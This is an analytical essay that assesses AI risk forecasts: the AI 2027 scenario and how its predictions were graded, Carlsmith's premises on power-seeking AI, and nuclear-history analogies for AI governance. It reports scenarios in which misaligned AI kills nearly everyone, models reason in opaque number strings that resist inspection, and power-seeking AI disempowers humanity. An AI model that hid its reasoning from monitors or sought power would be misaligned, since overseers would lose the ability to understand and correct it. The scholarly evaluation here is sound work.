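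Realists expected the division of the world between two superpowers to last, and they foresaw neither its end around 1990 nor the more fragmented order that followed. Coward and colleagues recount that critics then asked whether a theory that had missed all this could be trusted to explain the past and present either. So a political scientist who rejects AI scenarios cannot point to a proven method of forecasting large changes in world politics. The realists' failure does not make the scenarios more credible, though, and scenario writers still need their own record of accurate forecasts.

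One response was to give up on prediction of that kind. In *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems* (2000), Bernstein, Lebow, Stein and Weber argued that evolutionary biology was a better model for social science than physics, because accidents matter and people learn. They recommended reasoning forward with scenarios, in which an analyst sets out several possible paths, identifies what drives each one, and watches for signs of which path events are taking. In *Imagine a World in Which* (2016), Barma, Durbin, Lorber and Whitlark proposed a more modest use, in which scholars work through imagined futures to find research questions. Neither proposal requires anyone to believe that a particular scenario will happen.

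International relations scholars still reason ahead of the evidence when they think a question is important enough. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether a fast race to AGI would be dangerous. Sarah Kreps argued that the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals have, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued that speed itself makes companies and countries cut corners. Both mechanisms are plausible and could operate together. Because they are stated clearly, other researchers at least know what to measure.

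### What went into *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenarios at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They started from trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started over.

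Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021, in which he anticipated American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason by writing out intermediate steps. He also got many things wrong. One good earlier attempt is a reason to take the second seriously, though perhaps not a strong one, since people remember the forecasters who did well and forget the rest.

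The AI 2027 team first wrote the race ending, in which misaligned AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the slowdown ending was partly an attempt to work out what success would look like. For a while the team tried to write a version in which humanity had much longer than two or three months to solve the technical problem, but they could not find political assumptions for it that seemed realistic. The attempt tested a plan that depended on having more time, and the plan failed. This result would be more convincing if people with different views of Washington and Beijing had also tried and failed.

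About 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario. In a tabletop exercise, people take on roles such as a government or a company and decide what to do as a crisis develops. The version described in AI Futures Project's *About Us* takes four hours with 8 to 14 players. It begins in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The organisers start there because they consider it the last point in the story that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction. They have run the exercise more than 30 times, with players including AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. Most runs end in superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs escalate to a world war.

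These outcomes should not be treated as frequencies. Every run starts with the superhuman coder, the theft and the close race already in place, so no number of runs can show how likely those are. Players may also act differently than they would in a real crisis because they know that nobody will die. An exercise can still expose a bad plan. For example, it might show that the person playing the president has no way to learn what a company's newest model can do, which is worth knowing however unlikely the rest of the scenario is.

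*AI 2027* also describes a mechanism that researchers can look for directly. In the story, a new model in March 2027 stops reasoning in readable English and instead passes long strings of numbers from one step to the next, which makes its intentions much harder to inspect. The writers added that if models still reasoned mostly in honest English when they automated AI research, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Developers can check whether this change is happening, and can decide against it.

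### The assumption about automated research

Most of what happens after early 2027 in the story depends on AI speeding up AI research enough to turn decades of work into months. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divided the path to superintelligence into three gaps. For each gap, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help or extra computing power, and then how many times faster research would go with the AI systems available at the start and end of the gap.

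A simplified calculation gives nearly the same answer as their simulation. If the human-only time is T years, and the speed-up rises from a to b by a steady percentage as the work proceeds, the gap takes

T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a) years.

For the first gap, T is 4, a is 5 and b is 25, which gives 0.4 years, or about five months.

| Gap | Human-only time (median) | Speed-up | Calculated time | Time in the story |
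|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 5 months | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months | 3 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months | 1 month |

The human-only times add up to 118 years, which the speed-ups reduce to about ten months. If every speed-up were half as large, the same work would take about 21 months.

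The speed-ups are informed guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster. They put the overall gain at only fivefold because researchers would still have to decide which experiments to run and wait for them to finish. The 25-fold speed-up draws on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. The 80% interval for how long humans alone would take to close the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

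A political scientist could fairly object that the arithmetic makes a guess look like a measurement, but it also lets critics identify which number they dispute. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, adapted the companion model of when superhuman coders would arrive and forecast a later date, citing research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention.

### How the predictions have fared

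AI Futures Project could grade some of its predictions because they had dates and numbers. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. The predicted best score for mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, was 85%, and the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading American companies were within about two months of each other, while the scenario had the leader three to nine months ahead.

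The 65% depends on how the graders averaged the predictions. They averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Actual growth in the length of coding task that AI can complete was 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's model, but 66% of the pace on the team's published graph, which contained an error. None of this suggests bad faith, but an outside grader with rules fixed in advance would have been better.

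By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) estimated the pace at 70 to 90%. They counted public attention to AI as their biggest error, though they suspected they had measured it poorly. They also judged that China had not "woken up" by mid-2026, when the story has its leaders merge the country's AI research and put computing power into one project. In the race ending, the US and Chinese governments make a deal in 2028, whereas the actual governments agreed to start talks in September 2026. So far the scenario's predictions about technology have been more accurate than those about politics, although there are too few political predictions to be sure.

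In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had assigned a probability of less than 4% to an acceleration that large by November.

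The team's forecasts have therefore moved a long way in both directions in nineteen months. The milestones in the table differ slightly. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole research job, is harder to build.

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
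| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 among the most likely years; Lifland's median 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters expect it in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown |

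The December 2025 forecast came from a new model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which placed the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut that delay by more than a year, and most of the remaining delay disappeared in November. On present evidence, the original story was closer on timing than the more careful model that replaced it, but that evidence is mostly one report about one company.

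Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most other forecasters consistently expected progress to be slower than it was. The scenario therefore deserves real credit for its account of technical progress up to late 2026. Its writers explained that they based that part largely on extending straight lines, so the credit belongs mainly to trend extrapolation. That success provides little evidence about whether later systems will acquire hostile goals, or whether a committee will vote to keep racing.

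Politics also affects how people use forecasts. Coward and colleagues note that planners imagine futures that reflect political preferences, and use those futures to govern the present. Lifland and colleagues call for pausing, or at least substantially slowing, frontier AI development in the same post that revises their forecast dates. Their policy may well follow from their forecast, but readers could be more confident that it does if forecasters who opposed a pause had reached similar dates.

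### Vivid stories and likely ones

Adding detail to a story cannot make it more probable, but it often makes the story easier to believe. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported a test of two groups of professional forecasters. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other judged the chance that this would happen *and* the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, which cannot be right, since relations could also be suspended without an invasion.

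Lifland acknowledged this trade-off when he spoke to AXRP. The team wanted the story to be as detailed as possible while staying plausible, and hoped it would feel more real to readers than an abstract argument. For instance, the team had to give the AI systems a specific set of goals, and chose one that Lifland remembered rating as perhaps 10 or 20% likely. The complete story cannot be more likely than that one detail. A reader who finishes it believing that events will go roughly this way is more confident in the story than its writers were.

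Lifland pointed out that a writer who picks the most likely event at every step will produce an unrealistically uneventful future. Suppose that each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. Any given month will probably pass without one, but the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. A realistic scenario therefore needs some unlikely events, even though critics will be able to object that each one is unlikely.

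The best protection is probably to read several scenarios that start from different assumptions, as Bernstein and colleagues recommended. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to spread gradually, is useful to read alongside *AI 2027*. Comparing the two endings of *AI 2027* is less useful because they share everything up to late 2027.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Another approach is to reduce a scenario to the premises its conclusion needs. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for the worry that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that plan with a good understanding of how power works. He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

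| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
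| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The product is sensitive to the probabilities assigned to the middle premises. Carlsmith gave 40% to both the third and the fifth. A reader who gives both 80% gets 21%, and one who gives both 20% gets 1.3%, so fairly ordinary disagreements about two premises can change the answer sixteenfold. Using his own low and high values for every premise, Carlsmith got results of about 1% and about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10% depending on his mood.

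Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them allows for the dependence between premises that some critics complain about. The conditions themselves are hard to imagine. To judge the fifth premise, a reader must picture a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, and where people have failed to prevent it. Someone who answers with today's world in mind will probably give too low a probability. Raising the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises to 80% and 60% would bring the total to 9.5%.

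The number of premises also affects the result, because people are reluctant to give any premise 99%. Someone who gives every premise 90% gets a final probability of 53% with six premises and 35% with ten. To check for this, Carlsmith recast his argument in three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He thought this was a weak check because he had grown used to the original six premises, and he warned that a shorter argument can make it harder to see how many things have to happen.

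Catastrophes can also happen without all six premises being true. A company might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity. For this reason, Carlsmith called his figure a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. He left out other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. A reader who thinks disaster is the default could instead list the conditions for survival. If survival required four successes, each 80% likely, its probability would be 41%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it doesn't show whether catastrophe or survival should be the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

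Carlsmith raised two doubts that would remain however the premises were rearranged. Visions of the future of this general type have usually been wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that forecasters the company Good Judgment recruited from outside that circle put the overall probability at 1%. They gave the fifth premise a probability of 5%, while he had given it 40%.

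Researchers can at least look for evidence on one premise at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) did this with a closely related set of claims, including whether some AI systems will know when they are in training and whether capable, misaligned ones will seek power. Progress since 2021 bears most directly on Carlsmith's first two premises. Even if both were certain, multiplying his other numbers would give only 9.9%, so faster progress alone would barely account for his revision to more than 10%. The trends in computing power and coding that *AI 2027* got roughly right provide little evidence about the other four premises.

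## What can the history of nuclear weapons show about a race to build advanced AI?

Some of Carlsmith's premises concern how people behave as well as how machines do. Governments and companies may hurry to build dangerous systems, and they may or may not stop once they have seen the damage. History contains no superintelligent machines, but people have faced dangerous new technologies before, so it might provide evidence about how they would behave. AI risk researchers have studied the atomic bomb especially closely. Political scientists also use historical cases, so the two groups might be able to agree here, but they still have to decide how much one famous case can support.

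### The Baruch Plan

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating. After Hiroshima, similar ideas became official American policy. In March 1946, consultants including J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and run every nuclear activity with a military use. The United States would hand over its bombs in the last stage of the plan.

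President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch changed it to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to threaten violators with punishment that might include atomic attack. Baruch's version also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days with a plan that kept the veto and required the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

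Zaidi and Dafoe chose this episode because policymakers recognised from the start that the technology was powerful, many of them thought it threatened humanity's existence, and they argued openly about what to do. The science was complex and moving fast, and states were competing. Influential people in a country with a monopoly on a weapon also seriously considered giving it up, which is very hard to find elsewhere.

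They also list eleven ways in which the comparison is poor. Seven concern the technology:

- Private companies develop most AI, whereas states paid for and controlled early nuclear work.
- AI research is more open and more international.
- AI already has large economic uses, and newcomers can enter the field more easily.
- The dangers of AI are harder to grasp than those of a bomb.
- Accidents with AI are probably harder to prevent.
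- Nuclear tests and missile deployments are easier to detect than progress in AI.
- A state that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from further weapons, while nobody has identified a similar plateau for AI.

The remaining four concern the period. A catastrophic war had just ended, and the world had seen what the bomb did to two cities. The negotiators had recently been allies but had incompatible economic systems, and they knew less about each other than today's great powers do.

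This list is unusually candid, but readers cannot tell from it how much to discount the lessons. Some of the differences also work in opposite directions, and there is no obvious way to weigh them against each other. AI has had no Hiroshima to frighten governments into a deal, yet Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the interests of today's great powers were less opposed than those of Truman and Stalin.

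### A single observation

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the episode is to some extent a single observation, because one large shock could have changed how it ended. One failed plan is very weak evidence about how often such plans fail. They therefore put little weight on the outcome and study the many moments within the episode when people received information, formed beliefs and chose a strategy.

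Political scientists have a more formal version of this remedy, called process tracing, which means testing an explanation against the sequence of events and decisions inside a single case. If an explanation is true, it should have left certain traces, and the researcher looks for them. The value of a trace depends on how likely it would have been if the explanation were false:

odds after the search = odds before × P(trace if true) / P(trace if false)

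Suppose a piece of evidence would appear 95% of the time if an explanation were true and 50% of the time if it were false. Finding the evidence less than doubles the odds that the explanation is true, but failing to find it cuts those odds to a tenth of what they were. Methodologists call this a hoop test, because an explanation must pass it to remain plausible. In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence matters more than failing to find it. If the evidence would appear 20% of the time under a true explanation and 2% under a false one, finding it multiplies the odds by ten, while its absence lowers them by less than a fifth. These calculations don't depend on the number of cases, so a single case can support a causal claim about itself.

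Zaidi and Dafoe do not set out tests of this kind, but some of their claims can be tested this way. They argue that General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project and controlled access to its secrets, used secrecy to silence scientists who expected a Soviet bomb fairly soon, and that he was directly responsible for Truman's belief in a long American monopoly. If secrecy had kept the rival view from the government, senior officials should not have heard it. But Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, told the Secretary of War in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Bush also wrote to Truman in September 1945 to warn of a secret arms race, in a letter that the historian Alex Wellerstein quoted to Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. The strong version of the claim therefore fails its hoop test. A weaker version survives,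 in which Truman heard both sides and gave Groves's view more weight because Groves knew the secrets.

Their claim that secrecy damaged military planning has better support. A war plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. This gap is limited evidence on its own, because planners sometimes ask for weapons they know they don't have. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff also complained officially that Groves was denying them intelligence, which suggests that they didn't have it.

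The Soviet side is much harder to test. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control, and they quote Gromyko saying so forty years later. Gromyko's counterproposal is little help, because both a government that wanted only propaganda and a sincere one that feared an American bomb might demand that the Americans disarm first. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The remedy for having only one case therefore works better for studying the muddle in Washington than for establishing whether Moscow would ever have agreed, which matters more for judging whether a deal was possible.

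Their account of the outcome is also in some tension with their caveat that one shock might have changed everything. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough to produce it, and they doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. The two claims are compatible if the shock was very large, as in their example of Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945. But if the failure was overdetermined, Baruch's vanity and his fixation on the veto didn't cause it, and a future negotiator could avoid every American mistake of 1946 and still fail. Their advice to give technical experts a central role therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as the accuracy of scientists who expected a Soviet bomb within a few years, while one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would last until 1956.

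The most useful lesson of the episode is probably that any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack or theft. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the Baruch Plan called for it to show both immediately. An inspector who saw enough of an AI laboratory to rule out a secret project might similarly learn how its best system works. The 1946 talks illustrate this bargaining problem but did not test it, because no inspections began.

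### Rivals and secrets

Five countries worked on an atomic bomb during the Second World War, so its development offers more to compare than the failure to control it. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) calls this "something of a natural experiment", but it is not one in the political scientist's sense, because no lottery or outside accident decided which country got more money, uranium or physicists. Germany, for example, lost many of its best scientists because its government drove them out. The programmes were not independent either, since British scientists told the Americans that a uranium bomb would need fast neutrons, and Soviet spies took information from both. The comparison still helps identify which steps were hard, such as separating the right kind of uranium, because it shows where several teams got stuck.

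Fear of a German bomb was a main reason for the American and British programmes, and Ord finds it surprising that the two countries did so little to spy on the German one. Germany decided against an all-out effort in 1942, so for much of the war the Americans were racing a rival that had largely dropped out. Work did not slow when Germany surrendered in May 1945, which suggests that the race was not the only reason for the project. After overestimating the German programme during the war, American planners underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up.

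These two errors show that a government can badly overestimate or underestimate a technological rival, even when the stakes are enormous. That is relevant to Rendall and colleagues' doubt about whether China is racing to superintelligence. But it doesn't establish whether American officials are misjudging China now, or in which direction.

AI researchers have drawn different conclusions about secrecy from the same years. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with risks from advanced AI. She wanted to check whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk, as is sometimes claimed. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her findings, Szilard's secret patent of 1934 neither kept the idea hidden nor interested the military.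 He later persuaded many physicists to withhold results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused and published. Grace concluded that Szilard had probably slowed the German programme in expectation, but that this may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

The summary also says that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to begin weapons programmes. The dates are consistent with this, since Ord puts the decisive article on 22 April 1939 and a secret German meeting on fission a week later. But Ord also reports that Joliot-Curie, Enrico Fermi and Oppenheimer had each thought of a fission chain reaction within about a week of one another earlier that year. With so many people close behind, withholding the article might have caused only a short delay. Publication also did not always help rivals. The Soviets discovered a published American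 article on the element neptunium three years late, after espionage had drawn their attention to plutonium.

Ord is more pessimistic about keeping secrets. He estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Even censorship could reveal information. The official American history of the project, published in August 1945, mentioned a problem that could shut down reactors, and the censors cut the sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers noticed the cut when they compared the editions line by line. Ord infers that an AI laboratory would have to research safety while building a powerful system, because rivals would be too close behind for it to plan on using its lead to make the system safe afterwards.

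Ord's conclusion is sensible, but the history of the bomb supports it less firmly than he suggests. The Soviets had a very detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by October 1945 but did not test a bomb until August 1949. They still needed uranium, reactors and factories, and by Ord's figures scientific work accounted for only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost. So the leader in a race can lose its secrets quickly and still keep a lead of several years. For AI the lead could be shorter, because a thief who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has most of the finished product. That is a reason to accept Ord's advice, but it rests on a difference between AI and the bomb.

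Ord also considers the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, helped by communist sympathisers abroad. He expects spying to remain very effective, but says this is a guess.

Grace, Ord, and Zaidi and Dafoe disagree less about secrecy than they first appear to, because they asked different questions. Grace asked whether scientists' silence before and early in the war delayed an enemy. Ord asked whether wartime security kept out an ally's spies. Zaidi and Dafoe mostly studied how secrecy affected the government that imposed it, and concluded that it damaged deliberation and trust. Secrecy could have had all three effects, and someone deciding how securely an AI company should guard its research would need to weigh them against one another, but none of the three studies provides a way to do that.

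### Famous cases and forgotten ones

Researchers study Szilard because he turned out to be right. Wellerstein told Grace that in 1934 there was no good reason to think Szilard's idea would work, and that people who saw him as a bit of a crank were perhaps right. The patent depended on a nuclear reaction nobody had yet observed, and it contained many wrong ideas, which later accounts tend to leave out. Wellerstein also doubted that the letter Szilard and Einstein sent to Roosevelt in 1939 affected when the bomb was made. The decisive push came from a British report in 1941.

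Choosing cases by how they ended makes warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose 10 of 100 new technologies turn out to be catastrophic, and scientists gave early warnings about 9 of those 10 and about 45 of the 90 harmless ones. A historian who studies only the catastrophes will find that warnings preceded nearly all of them. But judging a new warning requires knowing what share of warnings come true, which in this example is 9 out of 54, or one in six. These figures are invented, and nobody has compiled a list of real warnings and their outcomes. Without one, sceptics who cite false alarms can't say how common they are either.

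Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan has a related problem. They say that radical proposals gain support when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. They chose the Baruch Plan partly because it involved a frightening new technology, and it also came during a crisis, so the study has no case in which either condition was missing. They mention efforts to put aviation under international control between 1920 and 1945 as perhaps the next best analogy. Those proposals came without a single shock like Hiroshima, so comparing them with the Baruch Plan would better test what the shock contributed.

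In a structured comparison, researchers ask the same questions about each case. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for RAND, an American research organisation, compares four technologies this way. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to use their rules as a model for AI, and partly because they differ from one another. The last column of the table summarises his account of how each one fared.

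| Technology | Security or safety risks | Civilian and military uses | High barriers to entry | Controllable physical assets | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ten states built weapons, fewer than many feared |
| Internet | No | Yes | Falling over time | Yes | Private bodies set standards by consensus |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No | Export controls failed to stop its spread |
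| Genetic engineering (as of 1975) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Scientists paused risky experiments, then agreed rules |

Comparing Vermeer's four technologies is better than studying a single case because the outcomes vary. The comparison still cannot show which feature matters, since every pair of technologies in the table differs in at least two ways. Export controls on encryption may have failed because there was nothing physical to seize, or because anyone with a computer could write the software. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations, and four technologies can cover at most four of them.

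Vermeer's best comparison is between two episodes in genetic engineering. In the 1970s scientists everywhere observed a voluntary pause on certain experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite Chinese regulations and public warnings, and researchers then disagreed about whether to call for another moratorium. By then the field was larger, more money was at stake, and the dispute was about ethics as well as safety. Vermeer infers that a pause in AI research is unlikely to work without agreement on the risks, and he notes that companies ignored the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter. The inference is plausible, but so much else changed between the two episodes that lack of agreement may not fully explain the different outcomes.

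Vermeer then suggests which technology to learn from, depending on how AI develops. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, nuclear rules may be useful. If it poses little risk, he suggests the approach used for the internet, and if it is dangerous but cheap, an approach closer to the one used for genetic engineering. He ends by repeating a joke that half the lessons of history are wrong and nobody knows which half. His advice is reasonable, but a reader can use it only after deciding how dangerous AI is, and the two sides of this dispute disagree about that.

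Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager argued more broadly in 2024 that no major powers have clearly restricted a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. This claim should appeal to political scientists because a single counterexample would refute it, but its wording leaves room to dispute counterexamples. Someone might point to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, and a defender could reply that the threat of retaliation was a substitute. To make the test fair, researchers would have to decide which technologies had substitutes before looking at what governments did about them.

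There may also be few cases. If governments had tried five times and failed every time, and the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, by the same calculation used for years without a catastrophe. So the claim is a good reason to doubt that the United States and China would simply give up advanced AI, but it isn't enough to conclude that they couldn't.

### Ideas and evidence

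Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, and followed up their references. She included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing law to particular AI applications.

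She sorted the 43 works into four areas: the early years of nuclear technology, security strategy between states, international institutions and treaties, and the regulation of safety within a country. Grace, Ord, and Zaidi and Dafoe all study the first. Work in the last area draws mostly on nuclear power stations, which have a long record of incidents, inspections and near misses. That record may be the most useful part of nuclear history for studying ordinary AI accidents, though few people think of it when they compare AI to the bomb.

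Hatz mainly argues that critics of the analogy expect too much similarity. She identifies three uses that do not need a close match. Nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence, which some researchers have adapted into strategies and mathematical models for AI. It also provides warnings about what fails. Finally, it widens the range of options people are willing to discuss, since governments once seriously considered handing a decisive weapon to an international body.

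Hatz's exclusion rules make this conclusion a little easier to reach. An author who thought the analogy useless would often have no nuclear lesson to recommend, and so would not be among the 43. The review is therefore a good guide to how people who accept the comparison use it, but is less useful for judging whether they should. She does discuss critics of the analogy, but most of them are from outside her sample.

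Borrowing a concept from nuclear history provides no evidence that it applies to AI. Mutual assured destruction described a situation in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. A group of researchers led by Dan Hendrycks has proposed an equivalent for AI, in which states deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the project. The nuclear concept helps to state the conditions this would need, such as being able to detect the project in time. Testing whether those conditions hold requires evidence about today's data centres and intelligence agencies.

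A warning needs more support because it contains a causal claim. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They advise against AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. This may well be good advice, but if Stalin would have rejected any plan, this one's unfairness made no difference to the outcome, and a fairer offer to China might fail too. Boudreaux and colleagues strengthen their case by contrasting the plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which succeeded once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. However, that treaty limited other countries more than it limited the superpowers.

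There is some evidence, though limited, for a wider range of options. One example is enough to refute the claim that no great power would ever propose giving up such a weapon, but it does not show that one would go through with it. Secretary of State James Byrnes came to support cooperation after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations, and by mid-1946 the administration was continuing talks mainly for propaganda. The period also provides examples of more alarming options. Generals and newspaper columnists called for a preventive war to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten one.

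Studies that compare different outcomes within nuclear history can show more. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's work on when the United States did and did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that complex technologies were harder to share because the two sides had to reveal more to each other, which required more trust. Researchers could look for the same conditions in talks about AI safety.

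### The case against the nuclear model

Many specialists in international security think the comparison misleads more than it helps. According to Hatz, they mostly object to plans to copy nuclear institutions, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Inspectors can count fuel rods and measure radiation, but software is easy to copy and hide. Private companies lead AI development, the technology changes faster than treaties do, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. The agency has also had trouble enforcing its rules on nuclear material, so even an exact copy would have weaknesses.

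The argument about inspection is strong, though it depends on what inspectors are looking for. Mauricio Baker, who compared AI with nuclear arms control, argued that verification might become manageable if it focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain, a little like enriched uranium. But they emit no radiation that inspectors could detect, and controlling them does nothing about a trained model that someone has already released.

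Zaidi and Dafoe describe a divided response to Hiroshima. Several authors in Hatz's review contrast today's disagreement about AI with a unified response to the bomb, and this common objection is weaker because that unity did not exist in Zaidi and Dafoe's account. Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race, and many American officials expected to stay ahead in one. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. The nuclear case is useful here because it undermines the assumption of unity, which both its critics and its admirers often make. If governments could not agree after seeing two cities destroyed, people who expect an AI disaster to bring about cooperation should be less confident.

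The most basic objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI is not a weapon. Matthijs Maas and others argue that the phrase "arms race" fits some military uses of AI but not the competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology that spreads through most of an economy. A country that gave up the bomb in 1946 would have lost a weapon and some hope of cheap electricity, while one that gave up advanced AI could lose much of its future growth. This makes restraint harder than it was for the bomb. The race may also be different if a country's success depends on how widely it uses the technology and not on whether it builds it first. Researchers who take that view, including Ding, have looked for precedents in the industrial revolutions.

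## What do past industrial revolutions show, and does the pattern hold for advanced AI?

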